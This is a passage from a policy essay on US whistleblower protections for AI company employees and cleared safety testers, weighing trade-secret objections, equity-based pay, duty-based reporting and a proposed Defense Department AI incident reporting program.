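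The main objection on behalf of companies is that a broad law would expose their secrets. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could hire a rival's employee to get the rival's model weights or algorithms. Companies would then have less reason to invest in research. Publishing details of a model's dangerous ability could also help someone reproduce it.

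These are good reasons to limit who may receive a report, but they don't justify protecting only reports of lawbreaking. The federal proposals already don't cover reports to rival companies or journalists. LawAI suggests that if companies are still worried, Congress could protect only reports to a designated government office that can keep them secure.

Security officials could object that one employee sees only part of a classified project. A tester may not know that another team has fixed the fault, or that the military has accepted the risk for a good reason. The government made a related argument in *MacLean*, warning against letting each employee decide what to reveal, but that case was about telling the press. If an employee takes a mistaken concern to a cleared investigator, the investigator can check it, and the secret stays inside the government. The mistake wastes some time and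 perhaps makes the relationship with the customer awkward.

Nobody knows exactly how specific a danger must be for a warning about it to be protected. Bullock and Arnold accept that fears of "highly speculative future harms" probably wouldn't qualify. Some signers of the 2024 letter were worried about such harms, so even Grassley's bill might not protect all the warnings that inspired it.

### What the proposals leave out

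Equity, which OpenAI used as leverage in 2024, is still a weak point in whistleblower protections. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash as lost pay, such an engineer's doubled award for a year out of work would be roughly $480,000 to $620,000, about what the engineer would have earned anyway. Ganz and Koch think existing case law probably lets employees recover lost equity, but they want this written into the law.

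They also want explicit protection for warnings that employees give as part of their normal duties. Otherwise a company could argue that a safety tester who reported a dangerous result was only doing their job and so wasn't a whistleblower. The intelligence whistleblower law already rules out that argument, but section 113 of the House draft does not. OpenAI's cleared safety researchers would be among the most exposed to this argument, since finding such problems is presumably their job.

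Sayidali and colleagues add that these bills would not protect unpaid outside testers, because they cover only people whom a company pays. The bills also do little for someone still deciding whether to speak, because they make silencing agreements unenforceable but don't penalize companies for imposing them.

Federal employees can already report unclassified wrongdoing to a newspaper in some cases. Ganz and Koch therefore go too far when they say that protecting disclosures to the public would be unprecedented in the United States, which is their reason for not recommending it. An AI bill could give company employees the same right as federal employees without covering classified information, though companies would resist it because of their trade secrets.

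For cleared staff, the most useful addition might be a better place to report. Ganz and Koch recommend that agencies receiving AI reports have technical experts who can evaluate them. Experts who evaluate a classified report must also have clearances and a need to know, and most Inspectors General probably have few such experts. In May 2026 a House Armed Services subcommittee proposed a program for reporting and analyzing AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department, according to Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). The proposal provides for protected disclosures but leaves many details vague. If Congress opened the program to contractors' employees and staffed it with cleared AI experts, the tester in San Francisco could report to someone allowed to see the evidence and able to understand it.
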